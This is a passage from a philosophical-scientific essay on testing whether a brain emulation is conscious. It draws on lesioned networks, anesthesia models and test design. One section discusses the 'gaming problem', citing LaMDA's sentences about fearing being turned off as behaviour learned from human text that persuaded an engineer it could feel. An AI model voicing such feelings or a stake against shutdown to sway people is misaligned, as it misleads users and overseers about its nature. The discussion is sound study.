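Phua states that the agents are not conscious and that the work concerns access, not experience. Pasquali and colleagues say the same about their networks. Yet the simplest higher-order theories seem to imply that both kinds of network are conscious, since each has a part that monitors another. Pasquali and colleagues, who are sympathetic to higher-order theories, avoid this conclusion by assuming that a simple second-order representation is unconscious unless the system builds further representations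 on top of it. A supporter of a higher-order theory who wants to count an emulation as conscious, but not these networks, needs a similar requirement.

### Damage far from the confidence output

A lesion can also leave a network without useful confidence estimates, without damaging the part that produces them. Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, trained networks to classify images, such as handwritten digits, and to predict the probability that each answer was right. Both outputs drew on the same layer, the last in a series, so neither had information the other lacked.

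To simulate the loss of V1, the researchers multiplied activity in the first layer by 0.01. The remaining activity represented signals that bypass V1. They then compared d′ with meta-d′, the d′ that a subject's confidence ratings imply. The two are equal if the subject uses all the information in her signal when rating her confidence, and meta-d′ is zero if her ratings don't distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones.

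Across 100 networks, d′ and meta-d′ were about equal before the lesion. Afterward, d′ stayed fairly high while meta-d′ fell to about zero. Confidence also fell, but that can't fully explain the drop in meta-d′, because the researchers set the boundaries between low and high confidence separately for the damaged networks. Even by those boundaries, right and wrong answers received nearly the same ratings.

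This is a better model of blindsight than cutting a wire to the confidence output, because the lesion is in the visual input, as it is in patients, and nobody could have predicted the result from the wiring diagram. It is less obvious why the lesion has this effect. In the intact networks, the direction of a single quantity from its midpoint gave the answer, and its distance from the midpoint gave the confidence. Shrinking all the signals by the same factor wouldn't by itself spoil the confidence ratings, because the strongest signals would still be the strongest. But the networks' later layers don't respond to signals in proportion to their size, so when the signals are weak, the confidence output might hardly vary with the strength of the evidence, even though the direction still comes through.

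Webb and colleagues note that, in some data, meta-d′ in blindsight is well below normal but above zero. Their model can produce that pattern too. Because it can match either result, its fit to patients is weaker evidence for the model, whichever result turns out to be right.

### Neglect without a single map of space

Several researchers have produced neglect by damaging networks. Around 1990, Michael Mozer weakened the left-side inputs to the attention mechanism of a word-reading model. The model then missed letters on the left, but its intact knowledge of vocabulary sometimes let it fill in the missing part of a real word, as patients sometimes do.

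Defining "left" is a harder problem. A patient might neglect what is to the left of her gaze, to the left of her body, or on the left side of each object, and these can be different places. If she looks far to her right, a cup directly in front of her is to the left of her gaze but not of her body. Pouget and Sejnowski (1997) note in *A new view of hemineglect* that researchers studying parietal damage had reached a wide range of conclusions about which of these matters.

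They propose that each parietal neuron combines several signals, such as where an image falls on the retina and which way the eyes are pointing, rather than using a single frame of reference. Mathematically, the neurons compute basis functions, building blocks that other areas can add together in different proportions to calculate where something is relative to the eyes, the head or the hand.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each neuron's response is a retinal factor multiplied by an eye-position factor, and that after a lesion in the right hemisphere both factors are 1 for the left and 2 for the right. An object to the left of the woman's gaze then produces a total response of 1 when her eyes point left and 2 when they point right. An object to the right of her gaze produces 2 and 4. Her response therefore depends on the object's position relative to both her gaze and her head. An experimenter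 who varied only one of these positions would find neglect in that frame of reference and might conclude that no other frame was involved.

Pouget and Sejnowski (1995), in *A Model of Spatial Representations in Parietal Cortex Explains Hemineglect*, lesioned a model of this kind and reproduced three features of neglect. When tasked with crossing out every line on a page, the model missed the leftmost ones. Its deficit affected several frames of reference at once. The deficit could also be centered on objects, so that the model missed an object's left side wherever the object was. A gradient helps explain this object-centered neglect. If responses get steadily weaker toward the left, the left end of any object gets a weaker response than its right end. Pouget and Sejnowski (2001), in *Simulating a lesion in a basis function model of spatial representations*, compared the model with patients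 at greater length.

The model has an advantage over many others because its building blocks resemble the responses physiologists had recorded from single parietal neurons. Another candidate comes from Heinke and Humphreys, who in *Attention, spatial representation and visual neglect* take a model of how people select one object among several and apply it to neglect and extinction. A patient with extinction misses something on one side only when something is also present on the other. As with covert face recognition, researchers have reproduced similar symptoms with different models.

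These simulations explain what patients leave out, but not choices like the one between the two houses. Farah's explanation might extend to those choices, and adding a measure of preference to a model of neglect would be fairly easy.

### When both abilities can fail alone

Neuropsychologists trust a double dissociation more than a single one. If one patient loses ability A and keeps B, B may just be easier. If another patient loses B and keeps A, this explanation no longer works, and researchers have often concluded that A and B depend on separate parts of the brain.

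John Bullinaria and Nick Chater tested this reasoning in the 1990s by damaging small networks that had learned two tasks. A small network can show a double dissociation even if it has no separate parts for the two tasks, because one unit may happen to matter a lot for the first task and another unit for the second. In a larger network that spreads each task over many units, such accidents tend to average out. A double dissociation in a small network may therefore be due only to the network's size, which is a reason to be careful about extending these results to an emulation with billions of neurons.

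In the self-model result, the lesion removed useful confidence but spared accuracy. This is a single dissociation, although Phua describes it as a double one. A double dissociation would also require another lesion that removes accuracy but spares useful confidence.

Something like the second half occurs in healthy people, although it sounds impossible. In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) analyzed data from 450 people who had judged whether items followed a set of rules and rated their confidence in each judgment. They used some of each person's answers to identify people performing at chance, then examined those people's remaining answers. These people were still no better than chance, but they were more confident when they were right.

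Blind insight is a problem for any model that produces both the answer and the confidence by applying different boundaries to one signal. If the signal carries no information about the right answer, its strength can't indicate which answers are right. A model of human reports should therefore be able to lose either the ability to answer correctly or the ability to judge its answers without losing the other, and an emulation of a person who shows blind insight should show it too.

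### From one dissociation to a profile

A defender of the lesion test can accept these results and reply that a single dissociation is easy to produce, since it takes only two outputs, one more fragile than the other. A detailed profile across many tasks and lesions would be much harder to get by accident. If a badly built network had an even chance of passing each of ten unrelated tests, it would pass all ten only about once in a thousand tries.

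Tests are seldom unrelated, however, and a simple model can pass more than one. Besides the blindsight pattern, Webb's networks showed a human bias in confidence. People feel surer when both the signal and the noise are strong than when both are weak, even if they are right equally often. Nobody trained the networks to do this, and the bias came from the range of images they had learned from. Networks trained on images with varying contrast but constant noise had a bias about five times as large, while those trained on images with constant contrast but varying noise had the opposite bias.

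The networks also matched the results of two experiments in which researchers disturbed people's brains with magnetic pulses. Random noise in the first layer made the answers worse but raised confidence, as pulses to V1 do. Noise in the last shared layer lowered meta-d′ more than d′, as pulses to part of the prefrontal cortex do. So a fairly ordinary image classifier with a second output can reproduce several patterns of performance and confidence, some of them under different kinds of damage.

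Webb and colleagues' network doesn't reproduce every effect of brain damage. In people, damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex can make confidence less accurate without affecting visual decisions, but lesioning the network's last shared layer didn't impair confidence separately from decisions. They suggest that training doesn't encourage units with similar functions to cluster, as neurons do in the brain, so a lesion can't easily impair one function and spare the other. An emulation would copy its layout from a person's brain, so it should pass this test even though the simpler network fails it.

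G.Y.'s profile would be even harder to reproduce, because it depends partly on how the experimenter words the question. None of these networks understands instructions, so they can't reproduce that part of the profile. Their outputs also count as reports only because a researcher has labeled one output unit "high bet" and another "low bet", and swapping the labels would change nothing in the network.

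An emulated woman would answer in English, so the operator could ask her what she meant by "guessing" or whether the left side looked dark or just absent. Two betting units can't answer such questions. Her answers would therefore be evidence that small networks can't supply, though a skeptic will reply that a longer conversation gives the operator only more of the same kind of evidence.

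## What simulated anesthesia reproduces

Unlike the lesioned networks, most models of anesthesia have no outputs that a researcher could label as answers or bets. They produce something like the signal that a brain scanner or an EEG cap would record, and researchers compare it with recordings from people who have stopped responding.

Researchers can simulate anesthesia in a brain model by fitting it, which means adjusting its parameters until its signal resembles recordings from anesthetized people. They can also change a property that the anesthetic changes in real neurons, such as how long inhibition lasts, and observe how the model's activity changes. Only the second, receptor-based method can predict what a drug does to brain activity, because a fitted model is adjusted to resemble the recordings. A fitted model can still predict other things, such as how an anesthetized brain reacts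 to a disturbance. Some models combine the two methods.

### From receptors to rhythms

When propofol makes people unresponsive, an alpha rhythm appears at the front of the head. In *Thalamocortical model for a propofol-induced α-rhythm associated with loss of consciousness*, Ching, Cimenser and colleagues (2010) built a model to explain this rhythm, coupling a network of excitatory and inhibitory cortical neurons to the thalamus. When they strengthened GABA inhibition, as propofol does, the loops between thalamus and cortex settled into a persistent, synchronous alpha rhythm. Cortical neurons locked into this rhythm might respond less to signals from outside, which would help explain why patients stop responding.

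Ching and colleagues knew which rhythm they wanted to explain, though, and models of this kind leave some choice of parameters. *Emergence from general anesthesia and the sleep-manifold* describes the usual goal as replicating features of the recorded EEG with biologically realistic parameters. Many combinations of values may be realistic. The model therefore shows that stronger inhibition could cause the alpha rhythm, but not that it does so in patients.

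Propofol also weakens the alpha rhythm that people have at the back of the head when their eyes are closed. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes a later model in which stronger inhibition started the frontal rhythm, but for the rhythm at the back to disappear, the simulated drug also had to reduce the HCN current, an electrical current in certain thalamic cells. An emulation with the right inhibition but the wrong HCN current might therefore match a patient's rhythms only at the front of the head.

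An operator who had set the simulated dose only by when the emulated woman stopped answering could use two patterns in the rhythms as independent checks. First, according to *Thalamocortical control of propofol phase-amplitude coupling*, the alpha rhythm is strongest at the troughs of the slow waves around the time a patient loses consciousness, but at their peaks under deeper anesthesia. Second, in 16 volunteers, slow waves increased after the person stopped responding and then leveled off even as the dose kept rising. The height at which they leveled off differed between people.

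A model can also predict effects its builders didn't set out to explain. *Neural masses and fields* describes work in which Bojak and colleagues found parameter values that reproduced changes in the frequency of the alpha rhythm under ketamine and propofol. Their model then predicted that the two drugs would partly counteract each other, which researchers can test by giving people both.

### How a slower synapse produces slow waves

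In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) modeled brain activity at increasing scales, from single neurons to the whole cortex. Their excitatory neurons show adaptation, meaning that each spike adds to a slow current that makes the next spike harder to trigger. The researchers connected 10,000 neurons, 80 percent of them excitatory, into a patch of cortex and derived equations for the patch's average activity. They then linked 68 such patches, one for each cortical region, using a map of human brain connections.

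Propofol was simulated by making the effect of each inhibitory signal fade more slowly. Ketamine and xenon were simulated by making the effect of each excitatory signal fade faster.

Activity in a patch can keep itself going because the neurons excite each other. Sacha and colleagues looked for firing rates at which the neurons give each other just enough input to continue at the same rate. In one example, with an inhibitory decay time of 5 milliseconds, they found three such rates. One was silence, another was a steady high rate, and the third was an unstable rate between them. Any small change from the unstable rate sends activity up to the high rate or down to silence. When they lengthened the decay time to 7 milliseconds, only silence was left.

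Slow waves occur near the border between these two situations. While the neurons fire, adaptation builds up until they can no longer sustain the high rate, and the patch falls silent. Adaptation then wears off, and the neurons can start firing again. Slower inhibition moves the patch closer to this border, so a small change at the synapse can switch the whole cortex from irregular activity to slow waves. The anesthetized model also responded less to stimulation, and its activity followed the anatomical connections more closely, as experiments have found in several species.

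Stronger adaptation can also produce slow waves, without any change in the synapses. Sacha and colleagues explain the slow waves of sleep this way. The amount of adaptation needed depends on the synaptic decay times. Propofol may also alter adaptation, because it affects levels of the signaling chemical acetylcholine. A modeler could therefore make slow waves appear at a particular dose by adjusting either adaptation or the decay times.

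Ketamine is harder to simulate this way. The model represents ketamine and xenon by the same kind of change, so it can distinguish them only by the size of that change. But in volunteers, the brain's response to a magnetic pulse stayed complex under ketamine and not under xenon. An emulation that treated the two drugs alike might therefore stop answering at the right dose of each, yet get the brain's response to the pulse badly wrong for one of them.

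### One model's equations

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Whole-brain modelling identifies distinct but convergent paths to unconsciousness in anaesthesia*, combined a receptor map with fitting. They used scans of 16 volunteers awake and under propofol, 21 patients with disorders of consciousness after severe brain injury, and 20 healthy controls. Their whole-brain model has 68 cortical regions, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory group of neurons. At every time step, the computer does the following for each region:

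1. It adds up the input to the excitatory group. This consists of a constant background current, excitation from the group itself and excitation from other regions, minus local inhibition. The excitation from each other region depends on the strength of the connection and on a number, G, that scales all these connections together.
2. It adds up the input to the inhibitory group, which comes from the background current and the local excitatory group, minus the inhibitory group's effect on itself.
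3. It converts each input into a firing rate. The rate is low for weak inputs and climbs almost in a straight line well above a threshold. The steepness of the climb is the gain.
4. It updates the synapses, with a little random noise. Excitation fades with a time constant of 100 milliseconds and inhibition with one of 10.
5. It converts the excitatory activity into a simulated scanner signal, using equations for blood flow and oxygen.

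The drug changes only the gain of the inhibitory groups. In region n, the computer multiplies this gain by

gₙ = 1 + s × dₙ

where dₙ is the region's density of GABA-A receptors, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s is the strength of the simulated drug. The densities come from scans of 16 other healthy people. If s is 0.52, the gain rises by 52 percent where receptors are densest and not at all where they are sparsest. Putting the published values into the equation for step 3, an input of 0.30 nanoamperes, slightly above the threshold, would make the inhibitory group in the densest region fire about 18 times a second instead of 16.

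Luppi and colleagues first set G so that the model resembled people who were awake. They then tried values of s from 0 to 1 and compared how the pattern of correlations between regions changed over time in the model and in people. The best-fitting value of s was 0.02 for the awake scans and 0.52 for the propofol scans.

They had therefore fitted the strength of the drug, but not the receptor map. When they shuffled the densities among regions, or gave every region the average density, the model matched the propofol scans less well. This is fairly good evidence that the location of the receptors matters. For the patients, whose best value of s was 0.40, the shuffled map did as well as the real one. That makes sense, because injury rather than propofol had changed their brain activity.

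The researchers also replaced the model's healthy wiring with the patients' average wiring. They expected this to worsen the fit overall, so they looked only at which group's scans the model matched better. It now matched the patients better than the controls, and the propofol scans better than the awake ones, although the volunteers given propofol had healthy wiring. Randomly rewiring the model had the same effect. An operator with only this measure might be unable to tell a drugged emulation from a damaged one.

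The groups that Luppi and colleagues studied don't quite fit their description of the results as paths to unconsciousness. Eleven of the 21 patients were minimally conscious, meaning they showed some behavioral signs of awareness. The volunteers had stopped responding to speech, but physical stimulation could still rouse them. Their average dose of propofol was between those used in two earlier experiments. In one, volunteers reported no experience, and in the other, most of the usable reports described a dream. Some volunteers may therefore have been dreaming when they were scanned.

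### Disturbing a fitted model

In *Perturbations in dynamical models of whole-brain activity*, Sanz Perl, Pallavicini and colleagues (2021) fitted a separate model to scans from each state of consciousness, rather than simulating a drug's action. The scans came from 81 people who were awake, asleep or under propofol, or who had disorders of consciousness. Each of the model's 90 regions is an oscillator with a parameter, *a*. If *a* is below zero, the region's activity dies down to noise. If it is above zero, the region keeps oscillating by itself, and near zero it switches between noise and oscillation.

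The researchers then applied a rhythmic input of increasing strength to matching regions in the left and right hemispheres, and checked whether the model's activity shifted toward another state. The models of propofol anesthesia and brain injury were hard to shift, while those of sleep were easier, especially light sleep. The models had not been fitted to this difference, but it agrees with ordinary experience. A loud noise may wake a sleeping person, while a patient under anesthesia can stay unconscious through surgery.

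The two teams disagree about how closely the state of brain-injured patients resembles propofol anesthesia. Sanz Perl and colleagues trained a program to distinguish deep sleep from waking. It could also distinguish propofol anesthesia from waking, but it didn't work for the patients. Luppi and colleagues found much more in common between the patients and people given propofol. An earlier study also found a similarity, and Sanz Perl and colleagues suspected that differences between groups of brain-injured patients explained why their own result contradicted it. Those differences might also explain the disagreement with Luppi and colleagues. Until researchers settle this, an emulation could match one team's signature of unconsciousness and not the other's.

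Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, simulated the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They gave one region of an 84-region model a pulse, measured the complexity of the model's activity over the next ten seconds, and divided it by the complexity of an identical run without the pulse. They varied only connection strength and the amount of noise. At one intermediate strength, the pulse raised complexity up to fivefold. Around the same setting, the undisturbed model also changed most between patterns of coordinated activity, a property they call fluidity.

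Part of the peak in simulated PCI may come from the method. The researchers kept only the highest score for each setting, but they ran more trials near the best setting, which made an unusually high score more likely there. They stimulated 17 regions 140 times each near that setting, giving 2,380 scores, and only six times each elsewhere, giving 102. The fluidity result doesn't have this problem.

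The human cutoff of 0.31 also doesn't apply to the simulated index, which is a ratio and covers ten seconds instead of a fraction of a second. The complexity of the model's undisturbed activity stayed high when the connections were very strong, even though the activity had become stereotyped. This resembles the result for Phua's agents, whose complexity was highest when they were disorganized.

Breyton and colleagues' drug data are EEG recordings from 15 people, five each for xenon, propofol and ketamine. They did not simulate the drugs in their model. In the recordings, fluidity tracked reported experience, separating people under xenon and propofol, who later reported none, from those who were awake or under ketamine, who did. The number of different activity patterns tracked wakefulness, separating waking from anesthesia in every person, including the ketamine dreamers. Both measures rise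 near the same setting in the model, so an operator who knew only the model would have had no way to choose between them.

### A virtual drug trial

Alnagger, Cardone and colleagues (2025), in *A Virtual Clinical Trial of Psychedelics to Treat Patients*, built a brain model for each of 46 patients with disorders of consciousness and 35 healthy controls. To test a model's stability, they made one region oscillate steadily for 100 seconds, then measured how strongly and for how long this disturbed the rest of the model. They first tried the test on models fitted to groups of people in different states.

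| State | Compared with | Difference in response (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive patients | Healthy controls | −0.52 |
| Minimally conscious patients | Healthy controls | −0.48 |
| Propofol | Awake | −0.54 |
| Dexmedetomidine | Awake | −0.32 |
| LSD | Placebo | 0.11 |
| Psilocybin | Placebo | 0.28 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. The researchers counted each simulation as a separate data point, giving 9,000 for each state, although the propofol model was based on only 13 people. The figures therefore measure differences between models and reflect little of how much people vary.

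To simulate LSD or psilocybin, Alnagger and colleagues compared models of healthy people with and without the drug, then applied the difference in parameters to each patient's model. The patients' models became more sensitive to disturbance, especially those of minimally conscious patients. The researchers present this as a "phase zero" trial, a step before giving the drugs to patients.

The method assumes that a drug changes an injured brain's parameters the same way it changes a healthy brain's. Luppi and colleagues mention zolpidem, which seems to be an exception. This sleeping pill strengthens GABA inhibition, yet it wakes some patients with disorders of consciousness. If researchers learned its effects from healthy volunteers and applied them to these patients' models, they would probably predict deeper unresponsiveness. An operator who anesthetized an emulation with parameter changes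 learned from other people would take a similar risk.

### Signatures without reports

Between them, these models show slow waves, a frontal alpha rhythm, weaker responses to stimulation and patterns of activity seen in unresponsive people. None of them can report anything, and nobody claims that they had experiences before the simulated anesthesia. Luppi, Cabral and colleagues (2023), in *Computational modelling in disorders of consciousness*, call current models "rather abstract" and say that researchers still need to test how faithfully they represent consciousness by comparing them with living brains.

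Cofré, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Whole-Brain Models to Explore Altered States of Consciousness from the Bottom Up*, recommend calculating signatures of consciousness in simulated brains as well as real ones, to find out which biological mechanisms produce them. This seems a good use for the models, and it doesn't require them to be conscious. But a signature counts as evidence about a silent patient only because other people with the same signature have woken up and reported what they experienced, or that they experienced nothing. A 68-region model can't give such reports, but an emulated woman could, and an operator could at least check whether her signatures agreed with them.

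Experiments with real drugs on living plants give a second reason for caution. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin found that chloroform and ether affected the movements of the sundew and the Venus flytrap, and Claude Bernard used ether to immobilize the leaves of *Mimosa pudica*, which normally fold when touched. *Touch, light, wounding* reports that the plants recover within minutes once the anesthetic is gone.

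Experiments by Yokawa and colleagues (2018) help explain this. *Anaesthetics and plants* cites them as showing that anesthetics stop plant movements by blocking action potentials, the electrical pulses that plants, like nerve cells, use as signals. *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap* (Scherzer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that under ether, signals from the flytrap's touch-sensitive hairs do not excite the trap.

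*Anaesthetics and plants* suggests that plants might lose awareness under anesthesia, as people do. But blocked signals already explain why an anesthetized Venus flytrap stays open, so its stillness is not further evidence that the plant was ever aware. Anesthetics also disrupt germination and growth toward light. *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* attributes these effects to the way anesthetic gases dissolve in cell membranes and bind to many proteins. A drug with such wide effects can stop an organism from responding for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

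### How much detail a drug test needs

The detail a simulation needs depends on which effect the operator wants to reproduce. Luppi and colleagues' model has no thalamus, and they kept only the part of its simulated scanner signal with cycles of about 11 seconds or longer, so it couldn't show an alpha rhythm of ten cycles a second. The oscillators in Sanz Perl and colleagues' study are also too slow, taking at least 14 seconds per cycle. More detail doesn't always help. When Luppi and colleagues added maps of three types of inhibitory neuron, their model didn't match the propofol scans significantly better.

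An emulation has to reproduce more than a scanner signal. To reproduce propofol's effect on memory and its differences from ketamine, the builders would probably need to know the types and positions of receptors on each kind of cell, how quickly each receptor opens and closes, and how the drug affects adaptation and memory. Electron microscopy provides little of this information. The builders could fill the gaps with averages from other people, as Luppi and colleagues did, but the emulation's response to the drug would then partly reflect those people rather than the person being emulated.

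The assumed target of an anesthetic can also be wrong. *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation* describes an example in plants. The local anesthetic lidocaine works in people by blocking a type of sodium channel. Plants don't have these channels, yet lidocaine stops mimosa leaves from folding, so it must be acting on something else in them.

A disputed hypothesis shows how this could affect an emulation. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in neurons' microtubules, the protein tubes that give cells their shape and help carry materials inside them, and that anesthetics work by disrupting these processes.

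Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested one prediction of this idea in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They injected rats with epothilone B, which stabilizes microtubules, or with an inactive solution. They then gave the rats isoflurane, an anesthetic gas, and timed how long each rat took to stop turning over when placed on its back. Rats given epothilone B took 69 seconds longer on average than they had before receiving it, according to *Conscious active inference II*, a later paper from the same laboratory.

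The result suggests that microtubules have some influence on anesthesia, and *Quantum theories of consciousness* says that a later study broadly replicated it. The result is much weaker evidence for quantum processes. Stabilizing microtubules might affect neural signaling through ordinary, non-quantum mechanisms, and the gas still anesthetized the rats. Turning over is also a measure of responsiveness rather than experience. A better test would be whether stronger anesthetics weaken quantum signals in microtubules more than weaker ones do, but *Quantum theories of consciousness* notes that only computer modeling has shown this relationship so far.

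Suppose, though, that isoflurane does act partly through microtubules, with or without quantum processes, and that an emulation leaves them out. The operator simulates isoflurane by strengthening inhibition, but the emulated woman keeps answering at doses that make patients stop. He strengthens inhibition further until she stops at the same dose as patients. The extra inhibition produces this match by making up for the missing effect on microtubules.

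The operator might discover the mistake by giving her simulated epothilone B before the isoflurane. The drug would make no difference to her because she has no microtubules for it to act on, but it delays anesthesia in rats and may do so in people. He could also try a second anesthetic that acts on inhibition but not on microtubules. If he left the other settings alone, the extra inhibition might make her too sensitive to the second anesthetic.

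### What would count as a simulated dream

None of these models has simulated a dream. In the study by Breyton and colleagues, it was human volunteers who dreamed under ketamine. A model with high complexity under simulated ketamine would resemble a dreaming brain on one measure, but this wouldn't show that it was dreaming.

An emulation could provide better evidence. While the drug disconnected the emulated woman from her simulated senses, the operator could compare the activity in her visual areas with the activity that particular sights had caused when she was awake. He might find a pattern he had seen only when she looked at dogs. If he wrote down "dog" before waking her, and she then described a dream about a dog, her report would match activity that had occurred in her brain under the drug. One match could be luck, so he would need many.

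She might also invent the dream as she woke. To check, the operator could save her state just before removing the drug, then wake her from that state 20 times with different random fluctuations. If she described the same dog each time, the dream must have left a trace in her brain before she started to wake. If she described a dog, then a train, then nothing, she was probably making up the dreams on waking, although a faint memory might also produce different reports.

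It would be harder to establish that she had a dream and forgot it. The operator might find the dog pattern during the drug and hear her say, on waking, that she had experienced nothing. But human visual areas can process an image that the person doesn't consciously see, as in the experiment with faces and houses in opposite colors. So the dog pattern might be a forgotten dream, or it might be processing that would not have been an experience even in a human brain.

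## Whether a match was predicted or built in

An emulated woman's description of a dream would be weak evidence of dreaming if her builders had adjusted the model until its answers resembled those of patients waking from propofol. The copied brain might have produced a dream, or the adjustments might have made the model say what patients tend to say. The same doubt applies when she denies seeing a light. The strength of a match as evidence therefore depends on how the builders made the emulation, especially which human data they used.

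### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss a version of this worry, which they call the gaming problem, in an essay for the magazine Aeon that YFile (2023) also carried. A system with no feelings can learn from human-generated data to produce the behavior that persuades people it has them, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone.

Their main example is LaMDA, a Google language model whose conversations persuaded one of the company's engineers, Blake Lemoine, that it could feel. LaMDA produced sentences about a deep fear of being turned off, which would be evidence of fear if a person said them. But LaMDA was trained on text full of descriptions of feelings that other people had found believable, and its designers built it to continue a conversation as a person might. It would probably have produced much the same sentences whether or not it felt anything.

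Behavior other than speech has the same weakness. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors, with a face that shows pain in response to pressure. A person's wince is evidence of pain because pain normally causes it, but the robot winces because of a rule copied from people. An octopus that nurses a wound, however, has no data about what people find convincing, so if it shows many different signs of pain, the best explanation is probably that it feels pain.

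Gaming removes evidence for feeling but isn't evidence against it. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to a later paper by Birch, makes this point about chatbots, arguing that people's bad reasons for thinking a chatbot is conscious don't show that it isn't.

Andrews and Birch tentatively exempt neuron-by-neuron emulations of animal brains. If an emulated fish showed the same signs of pain that had convinced researchers about real fish, they would see good reason to take the possibility of pain seriously. An emulation gets its behavior from copied wiring, so it doesn't need examples to imitate. The exemption could extend to human emulations, but only if the builders actually relied on the wiring.

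### How human data can get into an emulation

Linssen and Koene expect that builders may have to fit some parameters before an emulated network can perform tasks. Suppose two teams build emulations from the same woman's scan. One team fills the gaps in the scan with measurements of single cells and recordings of healthy brains, and uses no data from anyone with brain damage. The other adjusts its model until its answers match a large collection of human reports, including interviews with blindsight patients. Both teams then switch off the right V1, and both emulations point to lights on the left while denying that they see them.

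The match is a successful prediction for the team that used no patient data, since it could easily have failed. The other team made its adjustments in order to produce the match, so a mismatch would only have shown that the team hadn't finished. Its result is about as uninformative as the useless confidence ratings that the wiring of Phua's agents guaranteed, or a drug model's resemblance to the scans that researchers fitted it to.

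Some cases fall in between, such as a model tuned only on reports from healthy people. The emulated woman's statement that she sees a light would be weak evidence, since the model learned from people who say such things. Her denial after the lesion would still be a prediction, because the healthy people didn't deny seeing bright lights that they could point to accurately.

The number of free parameters also matters. Shiu and colleagues had one in their fly model and checked 164 predictions, which leaves little room to build in the answers. With a million free parameters, a team could probably match a few dozen patients even if much of the wiring was wrong.

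The scanned person may also have known about the human findings. If she had read about blindsight and the operator tells her emulation that he has disabled its V1, the emulation may say what it thinks blindsight patients say, without meaning to mislead him. Even a perfect copy could do this. The operator can reduce the problem by emulating someone who has never heard of blindsight, by not telling the emulation what he has changed, and by including sham lesions that change nothing. He can also give the most weight to details that few people know, such as the gap between G.Y.'s forced-choice and yes-no sensitivity for stationary stimuli.

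### An example with three hypotheses

Some invented numbers show how much the builders' methods matter. Suppose an observer considers three hypotheses about the emulated woman:

- *Conscious copy.* The model has the right organization, and she has experience.
- *Unconscious copy.* The model has the right organization, but she has no experience.
- *Imitation.* The model has the wrong organization and gives humanlike answers because of the data its builders used to tune it. For simplicity, assume that an imitation has no experience.

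The observer starts with a probability of 0.3 for each of the two kinds of copy and 0.4 for an imitation. A copy with the right organization should usually show the patients' pattern after the lesion, so she gives both kinds a 0.8 chance of matching. She gives an imitation only a 0.1 chance, because nobody tuned it on patients.

After a match, she multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a match under that hypothesis, which gives 0.24, 0.24 and 0.04. She then divides each by their sum, 0.52, to get her new probabilities. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a model whose builders did use patients' reports, so an imitation has a 0.7 chance of matching.

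| Hypothesis | Before the test | After a match, if an imitation had a 0.1 chance of matching | After a match, if an imitation had a 0.7 chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious copy | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Unconscious copy | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Imitation | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

A match raises the probability of experience from 0.30 to 0.46 if imitations seldom match, but only to 0.32 if they often do. Three matches in unrelated tests would raise it to 0.50 in the first case, but only to 0.35 in the second.

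The conscious copy and the unconscious copy remain equally likely because each has the same chance of matching. A match raises the probability of experience only by making imitation less likely. If the observer had initially thought a conscious copy five times as likely as an unconscious one, she would still think so after any number of matches.

### Designing a stronger test

A better test is one that an imitation would probably fail. Several precautions can help with this.

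1. *Freeze the parameters.* Before testing begins, the builders give a copy of the emulation to someone outside the team, who later confirms that the operator tested the same version. This weakens the hypothesis of an imitation that the builders kept adjusting until it passed.
2. *Keep the tested lesions and doses out of the fitting data.* The builders publish a list of everything they used. If any part of the model learned from text, the list has to include the text, because written accounts of blindsight are easy to find. The testers still need patients to compare the emulation with, so the best choice is a study whose results nobody has published yet. This is the most direct way to weaken the imitation hypothesis, since it should bring an imitation's chance of matching down from something like 0.7 toward 0.1.
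3. *Register the predictions.* The testers write down in advance what they expect for each lesion and dose, and which patients they will use for comparison. People with V1 damage vary so much that a team could otherwise search through the records until it found someone who resembled the emulated woman. This weakens the hypothesis that an imitation, or an inaccurate copy, matched by luck.
4. *Compare whole profiles.* The testers score sensitivity, criterion, confidence and the effect of wording together, and they count it as a failure if she does better than the patients. Linssen and Koene likewise don't treat their tests as a score to improve. This weakens the hypothesis of a simple imitation that reproduces one or two dissociations.
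5. *Test control models.* Linssen and Koene suggest comparing an emulation with surrogate models, such as versions that use different time steps. For this purpose the most useful controls would be deliberate imitations. The testers could scramble the emulation's connections and retune it until it spoke normally, or describe the lesion to a language model and ask it to answer as a patient would.

The control models let testers measure how often imitations pass instead of inventing a number. If seven out of ten deliberate imitations pass, a pass by the emulated woman does little to weaken the imitation hypothesis. If none of 50 passes, her pass weakens the hypothesis a great deal, at least for the kinds of imitation the testers thought of.

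Controls can also correct an explanation that seems obvious. Phua added noise to the internal activity of several kinds of agent. Agents with a workspace but no self-model broke down easily, because the workspace passed the noise on along with the information. Agents that also had a self-model withstood the noise well. They also withstood it in a control condition with the self-model switched off, so the self-model can't fully explain their robustness by filtering out noise as it compresses its input.

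None of these precautions weakens the hypothesis that the emulation is an unconscious copy, because an unconscious copy would pass the test as easily as a conscious one. Only an argument from outside the test, such as Chalmers's, could weaken it.

### Measures that need no report

Reports are the easiest part of the test for an imitation to pass, because people have written so much about their own experience. Researchers could instead infer what the emulated woman sees from involuntary signs.

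In 2015, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues recommended experiments of this kind, called no-report paradigms, to address a different problem. When someone presses a button each time she sees something, the brain activity involved in seeing gets mixed up with the activity involved in deciding and pressing.

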